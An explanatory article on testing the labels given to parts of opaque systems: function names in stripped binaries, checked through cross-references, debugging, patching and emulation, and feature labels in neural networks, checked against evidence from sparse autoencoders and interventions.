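# Confirming a label by cross-references and intervention in binaries and neural networks

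## What a function name and a feature label claim

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts do it to study malware, look for vulnerabilities and fix old programs that nobody can rebuild. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field with a similar problem. Its researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers inside it, which are also undocumented.

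People in both fields label parts with short descriptions of what each part does. In a compiled program, the part is usually a function, a block of code that other code can call, and the label is its name. An analyst might replace `sub_401A30`, a placeholder built from an address, with `check_licence`. In a neural network, the part is a feature, and the label is a phrase such as "tourism". Later work relies heavily on these labels. Someone who sees `check_licence` in a list of calls will probably not reread the function's code. But the label began as a guess, and its wording doesn't show whether anyone tested it.

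### What a stripped binary leaves to go on

Source code contains function and variable names, data types and comments that the processor doesn't need. A compiler drops the names and comments when it translates the program into machine instructions. With optimisation switched on, it also copies small functions into the places that call them (inlining), merges identical stretches of code and removes unreachable code, so the list of functions changes too. In *REFORGE*, Koller and Schmidt (2026) compiled 15 small C programs at four optimisation levels, and the number of functions they could still evaluate fell from 220 at the lowest level to 132 at the highest.

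The compiled file may still contain a table of function names, along with debugging records that tie each function to a line of source code. Developers usually remove these before release, leaving a stripped binary, which has no function or variable names.

Two kinds of tool make such a file readable. A disassembler translates the machine instructions into assembly language, a text form of the same instructions. A decompiler, such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra, reconstructs C-like code, with invented names in place of the originals. *REBENCH* (Won et al., 2026) gives the example of a tiny program that groups three numbers in a structure, reads them in with the library function `scanf` and returns their sum. In the version decompiled without symbols, three separate variables called `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14` replace the structure. The call to `scanf` and the addition remain, so a reader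 can see that the code adds three numbers but not what the numbers were for.

Analysts base a first guess at a function's name on text strings, constants, calls to system functions and familiar sequences of operations, which Yang, Grandel and colleagues call beacons in *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025). When those are missing, they fall back on the shape of the control flow. Software can also propose names. Some tools, as *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) recounts, match code against signatures of known library functions, which works only for function bodies the tool can reliably recognise. Others learn to predict names from examples, and some of these also take as input the functions that call the target and the functions it calls. More recently, analysts have asked a general-purpose language model for a name from a menu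 in the decompiler.

Language models often guess function names poorly, at least by the usual scores. Koller and Schmidt gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, decompiled functions from stripped binaries and asked for the names. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the original name, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing words. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.29. On more than half of the functions, the top answer shared no words with the real name, and exact matches ranged from 1.9% to 7.1%. Newer models have since appeared, and the corpus was small and synthetic. But part of the difficulty is that the body of a stripped function kept few meaningful words, a median of two excluding Ghidra's automatic names.

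Part of it also comes from the scoring. "Matrix multiplication" scores zero against `mat_multiply`, though it names the same operation, and Koller and Schmidt estimate that about one in seven zero-scoring answers was apt in this way. Human programmers would also do badly on exact match. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers independently pick the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time. Their own benchmark therefore gives credit for synonyms, but it can fail to penalize wrong words. In their worked example, the model proposes `get_file_name` for a function named `extract_trim_name` and scores 0.8. The method counts "trim" as missing but does not count "file" as wrong, even though an analyst who believed the name would look for a file.

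### How a feature gets its first label

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it processes the text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers for every token, and that list is the model's internal state for that token at that layer. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that produces one number, called its activation, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to a given input.

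Neurons look like the natural things to label, and some do respond to one recognisable concept. Information can also lie spread across many neurons, though, so researchers went looking for better units. The most popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the standard form. Let $h$ be an internal state of $d$ numbers. An encoder turns it into a much longer list $z = f(h)$, with one activation for each entry in the dictionary. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

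$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, and each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z),$$

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes using too many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Some versions instead keep the $k$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, the rule that *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) applies. Either way, according to *DECODE* (2026), typically fewer than 1% of the features are active on any one input.

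That objective rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, but it does not directly reward meaning. Researchers hope that the directions it produces will also correspond to concepts, and they often seem to. But a second training run can divide the same internal states into different features. A feature can also have unexpected gaps. *DECODE* describes feature absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept except on some arbitrary set of inputs, where another feature activates instead. This is a little like inlining, in that the analyst sees a unit whose boundaries they did not choose and may not notice.

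From here on, "feature" means either a neuron or a dictionary direction. A dictionary holds tens of thousands of features, so language models write most of the labels. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), the AI company Anthropic collects text samples on which a feature activates and asks a language model what they have in common. The model then uses its description to predict the feature's activation on other samples, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

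*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful method. It sorts documents into bins by the feature's peak activation, with a separate bin for documents on which the feature is inactive. It then samples documents across the bins, cuts a short snippet around the token where the feature is most active, and brackets every token with activation above 10% of the feature's maximum. A language model reads ten of these snippets and writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, a language model uses it to guess the bin of each of 50 documents.

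The inactive bin matters because the snippets that activate a feature can fit several labels. If a feature's strongest snippets all come from wedding speeches, "weddings", "proposing a toast" and "addressing a crowd" all fit, and more wedding speeches will not separate the three. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore class selected activating examples alone as weak evidence for a label, even when the label claims only to describe the feature.

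### Several claims under one phrase

A function name can describe behaviour or purpose. `string_length` describes behaviour, so an analyst can check it from the function's instructions alone. `check_licence` describes purpose. A routine that compares two strings could have identical instructions whether it checks a licence key or a password, so an analyst can understand exactly what it does and still give it the wrong name. To tell the two apart, analysts look at the function's callers and the data it accesses, which they find through cross-references, the recorded links between places in a binary.

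Feature labels conflate three claims. The first is about which inputs activate the feature. Testing it requires both label precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature, and label recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the label. The second is about which output words become more likely when someone turns the feature up. The third is that the model uses the concept, relying on this feature to represent it during ordinary computation.

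The inputs that activate a feature often differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that activates on words about cats and, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. Calling it "cat" is like naming a function after the type of its argument. They took 250 features from sparse autoencoders on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and kept the 215 for which they had well-supported descriptions of both the input and output meanings. In 70.7% of these, the two meanings were not equivalent.

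Most of these, 63.7% of the total, were what Liu and colleagues call shifts, where the two ends differ but have a sensible connection. For example, one feature activates on tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. For the other 7%, they could not establish a connection. One of these features activates on "progress" and related forms and promotes British usages such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

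The 70.7% figure depends on the line between "equivalent" and "shift", which looks blurry. A language model did the sorting, and the authors reviewed it. Construction materials leading to "mortar" and "limestone" counts as equivalent, while legal citations leading to "statutes" and "amended" counts as a shift. Broader categories would give a smaller number. The breaks are harder to dispute, and so are shifts like the one from currency terms to "Somalia" and "Iraqi", where the public label, "Currency and exchange rates", doesn't mention countries.

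### Encoded and used

The third claim, that the model uses the concept, is usually the one people want, and it is easy to assume without evidence. A network encodes information if somebody can recover it from the internal state, and uses that information if its later computation depends on it. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, adds a step between the two, where the information is present in a form that the system could use, whether or not it does.

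A binary can contain an old password that no instruction reads. Anyone can find it with a text viewer, but the program would run identically without it.

The standard way to show that a network encodes a property is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the property is there, but its accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much the model relied on the property for its task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reviews amnesic probing, a 2021 method that tests this reliance by removing the information a probe has found and observing the model's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out the same gap in human vision. Experimenters can read the category of a seen object from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those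 signals predict how the person will classify it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a clear example of probing and intervention disagreeing, in vision models that count objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe can read the count from the positions that correspond to the objects, but replacing the contents of those positions with contents from another image doesn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changes the answer, although probes recover little about the count from those positions.

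Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. They are trained to reconstruct the model's whole internal state, including parts the rest of the model doesn't use, so some of their features may well represent information that never affects the output. A label written from activating examples is therefore evidence only of what a feature encodes. An experiment can show that a feature matters to an answer without showing what job it does there. Hu, Jiang and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role.

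### What wrong labels do to readers

The best evidence on the harm of trusting an unchecked label comes from people reading binaries. In a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, 40 participants with some reverse-engineering experience (30 students, nine professionals and one unemployed person) read four short functions from well-known open-source projects. For each function, participants were randomly assigned to see either plain Hex-Rays output or the same output with variable names and types from DIRTY, a machine-learning tool. They then answered two questions about each function, of the kind a working analyst would ask.

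The added names and types made no significant difference to correctness. Participants who had them took about 26 seconds longer per question, but chance could easily produce a difference that size. Participants much preferred the machine-made names but showed no such preference for the types. The study used only four functions and could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the averages are not strong evidence that such names are useless.

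One of the four functions walks through a tree and calls a second function at every node. DIRTY proposed sensible labels for its arguments but swapped two of them, labelling the auxiliary data as a function and the function as plain data. Almost everyone who saw the plain output matched the arguments to their roles correctly, but nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's labels got it wrong, even though the code a few lines down calls the argument labelled as data. People who answered correctly tended to have checked how the arguments were used. One wrote, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Across all four functions, participants who answered wrongly had rated the suggested types as more helpful than those who answered correctly had.

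Wrong feature labels are harder to notice than DIRTY's wrong labels, which appeared on the same screen as the code that contradicted them. A language model often writes a feature's label from the same snippets that are shown beside it, so the snippets will nearly always seem to agree with the label.

Basque, Doria and colleagues, in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026), observed the whole process of analysis by people who could ask language models for summaries, function names and other suggestions. Each of the 24 novices and 24 experts analyzed two purpose-built programs of 26 functions, one with the language-model features on and one with them off. Participants explained in writing how to get at a secret file. Graders scored the explanations out of eight, and the rate of understanding was the score divided by the minutes spent.

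With a language model, the novices' rate rose by about 98%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from the experts'. The experts' rate did not measurably improve. Experts with a language model got through standard algorithms much faster, but took several times as long on two custom functions as experts without one.

The accuracy of the proposed names follows a similar pattern. On 13 functions that implement known algorithms, the models' names were right 85% of the time and the participants' own names 66%. Basque and colleagues call that gap significant but print a p-value of 0.4, presumably by mistake. On the other 37 functions, the models were right 57% of the time and the participants 65%, with no significant difference. This is roughly what we would expect from the distinction between behaviour and purpose, though the study did not sort names that way. A Base64 decoder can be recognised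 from its instructions, whereas the right name for a custom request handler depends on the program around it.

The harm from wrong suggestions was concentrated in a few cases. Three participants reported a buffer overflow, a common type of memory bug, that did not exist. A language model had suggested it each time, and each participant spent more than three times the average time on the function. Misunderstandings overall were no more common with a language model than without, appearing in ten write-ups in each group. Participants had access to models of the GPT-4o generation, and current models probably invent fewer bugs. It is less clear that people have become quicker at dismissing the bugs that models still invent.

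Participants who recovered more names, types and comments by hand understood the programs better, but the number that a language model filled in for them did not correlate with understanding. Renaming a function by hand after a machine had summarized it did correlate with faster understanding. Stronger analysts may simply rename more, so these correlations alone are weak evidence that naming helps. Basque and colleagues suspect that it does help, because it forces the analyst to commit to a hypothesis about the function. Their participants could test such a hypothesis only by reading more code, since the study's rules barred them from running the program.

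## Checking a function name against callers and data references

The evidence that distinguishes a licence check from a password check is outside the function, and an analyst can follow cross-references to it only if the disassembler has found those references.

### How a disassembler finds cross-references

Direct calls are easy to trace because the call instruction encodes the target's address. The disassembler reads that address and records the link. In the disassembler IDA, a call reference also creates a function at the target, according to Hex-Rays' *IDA C++ SDK 9.2*. The disassembler can then decode that function and follow its calls in turn. This method, called recursive descent, rarely mistakes data for code, but it finds only functions it can reach from code it has already decoded. In *SoK*, Pang, Yu and colleagues read the source code of nine open-source disassembly tools and tested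 them on 3,788 binaries. Recursive descent alone missed 49% of the code on average. The tools recover much of the rest by guessing, for example by searching the gaps for byte patterns that usually begin a function.

Finding references to data takes more guesswork. An instruction may contain the number `0x404010`, which could be the address of a string or just a number. Tools such as Ghidra and angr collect every constant in the instructions and every value of the right size in the data areas. They record a reference if the value, read as an address, points to an instruction or a legitimate piece of data. Rules of thumb reduce false matches. For example, Ghidra rejects values below 4096 and accepts a table of addresses only if it has at least two entries.

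Pressing X on a function in IDA lists the recorded references to it. Each reference also has a type. Hex-Rays' *Igor’s tip of the week #16* separates jumps and calls from data references, which may read a location, write to it or only take its address. The types help with naming, since `update_setting` is a poor name for a function that only reads a setting.

Pang and colleagues measured how complete these tables are, leaving out direct calls and jumps because they are trivial to find. On average, the open-source tools found 98% of the remaining references, and over 99.9% of the references they reported were real. Two commercial tools, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja, found 89% on average because they rely less on guesswork. On their worst binaries, Ghidra found only 20% of the references and IDA Pro found 25%. The study used tool versions from 2020 or earlier and unobfuscated binaries from mainstream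 compilers.

### What a proposed name predicts

Suppose an analyst suspects that `sub_401A30`, a function that compares two strings and returns 0 or 1, is `check_licence`. That behaviour would also fit `check_password` or `same_filename`, so the analyst needs evidence that distinguishes the three.

The callers' arguments are a good place to start. If the name is right, one of the two strings should come from wherever the program stores its key or prompts the user for it, such as a settings file or a registration window. A string from a login form would count against the name. *Practical Malware Analysis* (Sikorski and Honig, 2012) recommends cross-references because they lead the analyst straight to where a caller sets up its parameters. Working out the arguments is slow, however. *RE-Mind*, by Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues, recorded 39 novices and 33 experts reading the disassembly of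 two small stripped programs. Both groups spent the largest share of their time on the code that prepares arguments for a call, 19% for the experts and 18% for the novices.

Callers of `check_licence` should also branch on its return value, and one branch should restrict the program or show the user an error. If every caller ignores the result, or uses it to sort a list, the name is wrong. How a caller handles a return value can also rule out a suspected bug. One reverse engineer noticed that a program allocated memory for a variable, called a function to fill it in, and then read it. Some paths through the function never wrote to the variable, so the program might have read garbage. But all of those paths returned -1, and the caller exits if the function returns -1.

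Callees are most helpful when they are system functions. A dynamically linked program uses library code at run time, so it has to list the names of the functions it needs, and those names survive stripping. A licence check might read a file, compute a hash or contact a server, but it has no obvious reason to record from the microphone. Calls to general-purpose functions, such as those that copy memory, provide almost no evidence because they would fit nearly any name.

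Analysts often find the function by searching for a string. In another case from the same study, an analyst started a program and saw a pop-up about the limited features of the free version. There was nowhere to type a code, so he reasoned that the program must check the licence over the web. He searched the disassembly for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby. The string's location alone doesn't confirm the name, because the function that displays "licence expired" may be a general message routine. To confirm the name `check_licence`, the analyst would want to see that the function's result determines whether the message appears.

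Constants can identify both algorithms and subject matter. A third analyst, working on a card game, found a short function that filled an array with the values 0 to 51 and another variable with 0 to 4. He took the first for a deck of cards and the second for a poker hand, then stopped reading and went back to the caller. If `reset_deck` is the right name for the function, other functions should shuffle that array or deal from it, and an analyst can check this by following cross-references to the array.

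The same applies to any data that several functions share. If `check_licence` stores its result in a global variable, the functions that read the variable should belong to paid features. If `check_licence` reads what looks like an expiry date from a structure, other functions should treat the same field as a date. A function that adds the field to a file size would refute the date interpretation and probably weaken the case for the name `check_licence`.

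### Sixteen reverse engineers at work

The cases of the unwritten variable, the pop-up and the card game come from *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* by Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), who interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. The participants analysed malware, looked for vulnerabilities or did both. Each picked a program they had recently analysed and repeated the analysis, nearly always while sharing their screen. The interviewer asked what they suspected, why, and how they tested it. Three used practice programs because their real work was confidential. Sessions lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original analyses had taken from several hours to weeks.

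Votipka and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In the overview, the analyst gets a rough idea of the program and decides where to look. In sub-component scanning, they skim selected functions for signs of what the code does and form hypotheses. In focused experimentation, they test a specific hypothesis, then return to scanning with the result. The first two phases mostly use static methods, which examine the code without running it, while the third mostly involves running it.

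| Phase | Method | Static or runtime | Participants (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | List strings and calls to system or library functions | Static | 15 |
| Overview | Run the program and watch its basic behaviour | Runtime | 7 |
| Scanning | Look for telling system or library calls | Static | 15 |
| Scanning | Look for telling strings | Static | 15 |
| Scanning | Look for familiar control-flow structures | Static | 13 |
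| Scanning | Look for telling constants | Static | 11 |
| Scanning | Look for telling variable names | Static | 11 |
| Scanning | Follow particular data-flow paths | Static | 8 |
| Scanning | Follow particular control-flow paths | Static | 7 |
| Scanning | Consider the code's place in the overall program flow | Static | 6 |
| Experimentation | Run the code under chosen conditions | Runtime | 13 |
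| Experimentation | Use a debugger | Runtime | 12 |
| Experimentation | Watch network traffic or files | Runtime | 8 |
| Experimentation | Rewrite the code and compare outputs | Runtime | 8 |
| Experimentation | Change registry values | Runtime | 7 |
| Experimentation | Vary the inputs by hand | Runtime | 6 |
| Experimentation | Patch the binary | Runtime | 5 |
| Experimentation | Compare with a public implementation | Runtime | 5 |
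| Experimentation | Read line by line | Static | 9 |

These are counts of participants who mentioned or demonstrated a method. They don't measure how often participants use it or how well it works. Much of the scanning stayed inside one function. Nearly everyone looked for strings and calls, but only seven people traced how a function's input was used, and four did so for its output. Participants rarely settled a question by reading code line by line. Those who did read this way chose to because the code was simple or would take too much setup to run, and none of them read more than 50 lines this way.

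Fourteen participants renamed variables as they went. One malware analyst changed a call to a bare address to "read file" so that he would know what it did the next time he saw it.

In one of the study's examples, several weak clues together supported one name for a function in a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). A malware analyst first noticed strings containing the addresses of well-known websites, which nearly any machine with internet access can reach. These alone could have been targets for an attack or pages to download. He then saw that the code tried to connect to each site. From a constant near the end, he worked out that the function returned a non-zero value if a connection succeeded. He concluded that the function was checking whether the infected machine was online, which he said is what such activity usually means.

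Much of the evidence comes from the return value. A function that fetched instructions from those sites would need to pass on what it received, but this one reports only success or failure. The callers provide another test of the name `check_connectivity`. If it is right, they should do something like wait or give up when the function returns zero. A caller that counted successful connections to measure the strength of an attack would suggest a different name, even if the function's code were identical.

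### Missing and misleading links

Many functions have callers that a disassembler can't find. In an indirect call, the program fetches the target's address from a register or from memory, so the instruction doesn't contain it. Programs use indirect calls for purposes such as callbacks and tables of command handlers. In the versions Pang and colleagues studied, Ghidra could sometimes resolve an indirect call by following a constant address through the calling function, while angr looked only within a single uninterrupted run of instructions. An empty list of callers therefore doesn't show that a function is unused.

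Sometimes a data reference provides the missing evidence for a name. For example, a function's address in a table beside the text of a command is fairly good evidence for the function's name. But Ghidra's rule that a table needs at least two entries accounted for 97% of the references it missed, and such a rule can drop a lone callback pointer. IDA lets analysts add a missing reference by hand, which Hex-Rays suggests for repairing the control flow of obfuscated functions.

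Machine learning can predict some of the missing links between callers and functions. *Resolving Indirect Calls in Binary Code via Cross-Reference Augmented Graph Neural Networks* (2025) introduces NeuCall, which adds cross-references to a graph of the program's control flow and predicts where each indirect call goes. On a corpus of 2,680 stripped binaries, it outperformed the best earlier model. Using a predicted caller to confirm a function name means checking one guess against another.

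Malware authors deliberately remove links. One of Votipka's participants became suspicious on seeing `GetProcAddress`, a Windows function that looks up other functions by name while the program runs. He thought the malware was using it to keep incriminating calls out of the list of imports. Many malicious programs are also packed, meaning they stay scrambled until they run, and an analyst has to unpack them before the strings and imports make sense. Even in a benign program, static linking copies library code into the file, so a function that would have been a named import becomes another unnamed function. Nance and Eagle note in *The Ghidra Book* (2026) that there is then no easy way to tell which functions came from a library.

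Compiler optimizations can make these references misleading in ways that are harder to notice. Inlining puts a callee's strings and constants in the caller, which then appears to do two jobs. Compilers may also merge identical code. If a licence check and a password check compile to the same instructions, the compiler may keep one copy and send both sets of callers to it. Neither original name is right for the merged function, but an analyst who checks only the first caller won't notice.

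Some recorded references are false. In tests by Pang and colleagues, 96% of Ghidra's false references came from numbers that happened to equal valid addresses. These errors are rare overall, but a name based on a single data reference could be based on one of them, so it is worth checking that the instruction uses the number as an address.

A genuine constant can mislead as well. Seven of Votipka's participants searched the web for constants or strings they thought were unique to an algorithm. One gave the example of MD5, a hash function with distinctive starting values. This usually works, but the constant shows only where the code probably came from. The author may have changed the rest, so the same participant also compared a suspected Blowfish cipher with a public implementation. Nance and Eagle demonstrate the problem with `file`, a utility that recognises file types partly by their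 first few bytes. Changing the first four bytes of any file to `CA FE BA BE` makes the utility identify it as compiled Java.

### Predicting names from calling context

Tools that predict function names can use the same evidence. *SymLM* (Jin, Pei and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to combine a function's own code with the behaviour of its callers and callees. It starts from a model that has learned how instructions change values during execution. This model turns the function, and each caller and callee inside the binary, into a list of numbers. Library functions whose code is missing get their numbers from a lookup table. SymLM then combines all the lists and predicts the words of the name.

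Jin and colleagues illustrate the need for context with `analogRead`, a function from the firmware of a small device. It shifts some bits but mainly calls `adc_read_value`, which reads from an analogue-to-digital converter. A reader who didn't know what `adc_read_value` does would see little more than arithmetic on a number of unknown origin.

Adding calling context to SymLM's training raised its average F1 score from 0.596 to 0.643, a modest gain of less than five points. The SymLM paper gives the two scores in reverse, but the 7.9% improvement it reports only fits this order. Context also can't replace the function's own code. An earlier system, NERO, used only a function's calls and their arguments, and SymLM's F1 was 35% higher on NERO's own dataset. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the missing instructions don't account for the whole gap.

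The context experiment doesn't show how much neighbours help on unfamiliar software. On binaries from 12 projects that SymLM had not trained on, its F1 was below 0.1. It got at least part of the name right for 172 of the 1,061 functions in eight firmware images. It called `analogRead` "read" because "analog" was missing from its vocabulary. General-purpose language models don't have that limitation, and newer tools give them the context as text.

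*Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) describes one such tool. It starts with functions that call no others and asks a language model for a short summary and a name for each. It then works up through the callers, giving the model each caller's decompiled code with the callees' new names filled in, plus a summary of every function the caller calls directly. If functions call one another in a loop, the tool uses placeholder summaries and comes back to them later.

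Processing callees before callers makes sense for understanding what code does, since a function's behavior often depends on its callees. But the model names each callee before processing its callers, which often contain the evidence of its purpose. Outside loops, the procedure as described has no step that passes this evidence back to the callee.

### How a wrong name spreads

Using neighbours' names as evidence can also spread errors. Suppose a backup program has a low-level function that compresses data. Compressed data looks much like encrypted data, so a language model names the function `encrypt_buffer`. Its caller applies it to every file in a folder, so the model names the caller `encrypt_files`. The function that calls `encrypt_files` then deletes old copies, which makes the program look like ransomware. All three functions' names agree because of the same initial mistake.

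In the malware agent, a wrong function name could also cause errors in later analysis. After renaming, a language model reads each function and its summary and suggests matching entries from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The prompt asks for an over-inclusive list, with a confidence score for each entry. A high score would be weak evidence of a match if the model had based it on an invented name.

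Koller and Schmidt cite a framework for binary analysis whose central point is that uncertainty compounds across tools and stages. If a tool misses an indirect call, a function can lose its most informative caller and get a poor name, which then becomes part of the evidence for naming other functions. SymLM avoids some of this because it uses the code of neighbouring functions rather than names a model has guessed for them, but it can't avoid errors in the call graph. The improvement from 0.596 to 0.643 averages over the functions that context helped and those it harmed, so it doesn't show how often context does harm.

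People spread wrong names in the same way. An analyst who renames a call to "read file" will probably interpret the surrounding code as file handling. Wrong names are especially risky on the functions with the most callers, because they appear in so many places. Analysts may also give these functions little attention. One of Votipka's participants skipped any function with 100 cross-references, assuming it was probably an error check added by the compiler.

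Imported function names and strings are safer evidence than guessed names because nobody had to infer them, although a malware author can plant misleading ones. An analyst can test how much a caller's name depends on a guess by restoring the callee's placeholder name and rereading the caller. If the caller's name, `encrypt_files`, no longer seems justified when the callee appears as `sub_4022C0`, it had no support apart from the guess.

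## Testing a function name by running the code

Running the code can expose wrong names that support one another, because the result doesn't depend on the names of surrounding functions. In the backup program, `encrypt_buffer` and `encrypt_files` both came from mistaking compression for encryption. To check, an analyst can give the low-level function a thousand zero bytes. A compressor would shrink them to a few dozen bytes at most, while an ordinary cipher would return at least a thousand.

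An analyst can run the whole program and interfere with it at chosen points, or take one function out and run it alone. Running the whole program shows what data the function really receives and what happens afterwards, while isolating the function lets the analyst control its inputs.

### Pausing and changing a running program

A debugger controls another program while it runs. The analyst sets a breakpoint on an instruction, and the debugger usually overwrites the start of that instruction with a special one that stops the program. When the program stops there, the analyst can read its memory and its registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. The debugger then restores the original instruction and lets the program continue.

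An analyst who suspects that `sub_401A30` is the licence check sets a breakpoint on its first instruction and types a made-up key, `QQ-7731`, into the registration window. If the program pauses and one of the two strings passed to the function is `QQ-7731`, the function receives the key. If the program also pauses at the login screen, with a password as one of the strings, the name `check_licence` is too narrow. If the program never pauses, the name is probably wrong, though the program might check the key only when it next starts.

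Breakpoints also help find callers that a disassembler misses. When a program calls a function, it saves the return address, which identifies the caller even if the call was indirect. A watchpoint pauses the program whenever an instruction reads or writes a chosen memory location. A watchpoint on the variable that stores the licence result would show which of the functions that ran used that result.

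One analyst whom Votipka and colleagues observed thought that a program would reach some possibly vulnerable code only if she gave it two input files with a particular string in the first line. She ran the program in a debugger with those files and traced execution to see what was in memory at that point. A run without the string would complete the test, since if she was right, the program shouldn't reach the code by accident or by another route.

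Watching the program run can still leave the cause unclear. If the function returns 0 and the program then shows an error, a failed connection to the licence server could have caused both. To find out, the analyst pauses the program just after the function returns, changes the 0 in the return register to 1, and lets the program continue. If the paid features open despite the bad key, the return value controls access. Changing 1 to 0 after entering a valid key should lock them again. If neither change has any effect, another part of the program controls access.

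Patching makes this kind of change in the program's own instructions. On x86 processors, a direct call normally takes five bytes, and so does an instruction that puts a number in the return register. The analyst can therefore overwrite the call with "set the result to 1" without moving the code around it. One malware analyst in the same study patched a sample's check for a debugger so that it always returned false.

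Patching the function itself, rather than one call to it, changes the result everywhere the function is used. If `sub_401A30` is a general string comparison, forcing it to return 1 everywhere would make the login screen accept any password and might make a file search return every file. If only the licensing changes, `check_licence` is a better name than `strings_equal`. Patching out a call also removes the function's other effects. If a licence check also fills in the customer's name, removing the call might make the program crash later when it prints the name, and that crash would not be evidence about licences.

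Some programs are hard to run. An analyst working on software from a cheap camera stayed with the disassembly because the program relied on a shared memory map and emulation would have taken too long to set up. When a program does run, language-model agents of the kind tested in *Reveree* (2026) can run it under a debugger in place of a human analyst.

### Running one function alone

An emulator imitates a processor in software, so it can run a single function without starting the program around it. *Sibyl* (Mougey, 2014) uses this to find well-known library functions in stripped binaries. It treats each function as a black box whose inputs are the arguments and the initial memory contents, and whose outputs are the return value and the final memory contents. The same test can therefore recognise simple, heavily optimised and deliberately obscured versions of a function.

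Sibyl sets up a minimal virtual machine that contains the binary and some working memory. It puts test inputs where the function reads its arguments, following the calling convention, which is the processor and compiler's rules for passing them. It then runs the function and compares its output with the expected results. Many functions crash because they receive a number where they need an address, or loop for a very long time because they receive an address where they need a count. Sibyl moves on after a crash and, by default, stops any test still running after two seconds.

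For example, to test whether a function is `strlen`, which returns the length of a string, Sibyl stores the 14-character string "Hello %sworld!" in read-only memory and passes the function its address. If the function returns 14, it might be `strlen`, or it might return 14 for any input, so Sibyl repeats the test with a different string. The read-only memory adds a further check, because a function that tried to alter the string would crash.

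Other functions could still pass. One that counts characters up to the first line break would agree with `strlen` on any string without a line break, and one that counts characters rather than bytes would agree on plain English text. To tell the second from `strlen`, the analyst needs a string such as "é", which is one character but takes two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding. In slides on *Sibyl*, Mougey gives a simpler example. A function that turns 2 and 2 into 4 could be adding, multiplying or raising to a power. The inputs 2 and 3 would distinguish them, since the three operations give 5, 6 and 8.

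Mougey ran Sibyl from IDA on BusyBox, which packs many standard Linux utilities into one program. Sibyl tested 3,085 functions in about 43 seconds and found 21 candidates. It marks each one in the disassembly with a comment such as "memmove?". The question mark is appropriate, since two addresses matched `strcmp`, which compares strings, and two matched `atoi`, which converts text to a number.

Those duplicates needn't be errors. A program can contain two copies of a function, and `atoi` and `atol` do the same thing on a 32-bit processor, so no input could distinguish them. Mougey reports that 26 tests found 48 functions in a BusyBox build for ARM processors, so some tests matched more than once. A build for MIPS processors gave only 16. None of these counts comes with a list of the functions actually present, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

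Mougey points out that false positives are unavoidable in general, because ruling them out would mean trying every possible input. A function of two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion runs per second, and strings have no fixed maximum length.

With the right calling convention, Sibyl should find every function it has a test for, but it can miss one if the emulator has a bug, the test is wrong, or the function calls something outside the binary, such as the system's memory allocator. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a name until the analyst has checked that the function ran properly.

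Sibyl can also learn new tests from a program that uses a known function. In Mougey's example, it records OpenSSL's `SHA1_Update`, which feeds data into the SHA-1 hash function. For one run, the input is "abc", and the test checks that the function returns 1, stores the three letters and records a length of 24 bits. That input alone couldn't distinguish SHA-1 from its predecessor, SHA-0, because the function does no hashing until it has collected 64 bytes. The generated test combines several such runs, and at least one must supply enough data to trigger hashing.

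### Why a copying test needs overlapping buffers

`memcpy` and `memmove` both copy a given number of bytes from one place in memory to another. If the two places don't overlap, the functions give identical results whatever the data. They can differ only when the places overlap. `memmove` must then give the same result as if it had first saved the source somewhere else, while the C standards leave the behaviour of `memcpy` undefined, as MathWorks' *Copy of overlapping memory* explains.

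Suppose memory contains `ABCDEFG` and the analyst uses the function to copy the first five letters two places to the right. A correct `memmove` gives `ABABCDE`. A simple `memcpy` that copies one letter at a time from the left gives `ABABABA`, because it overwrites the C and D before copying them. A Linux kernel test, android-kvm's *memcpy kunit*, also copies five bytes from the start of a buffer to a position two bytes in.

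The analyst should try copying in both directions. When the destination is to the left of the source, the simple `memcpy` reads each letter before overwriting it and gets the right answer. A version that copies from the right would fail there but succeed when the destination is to the right of the source.

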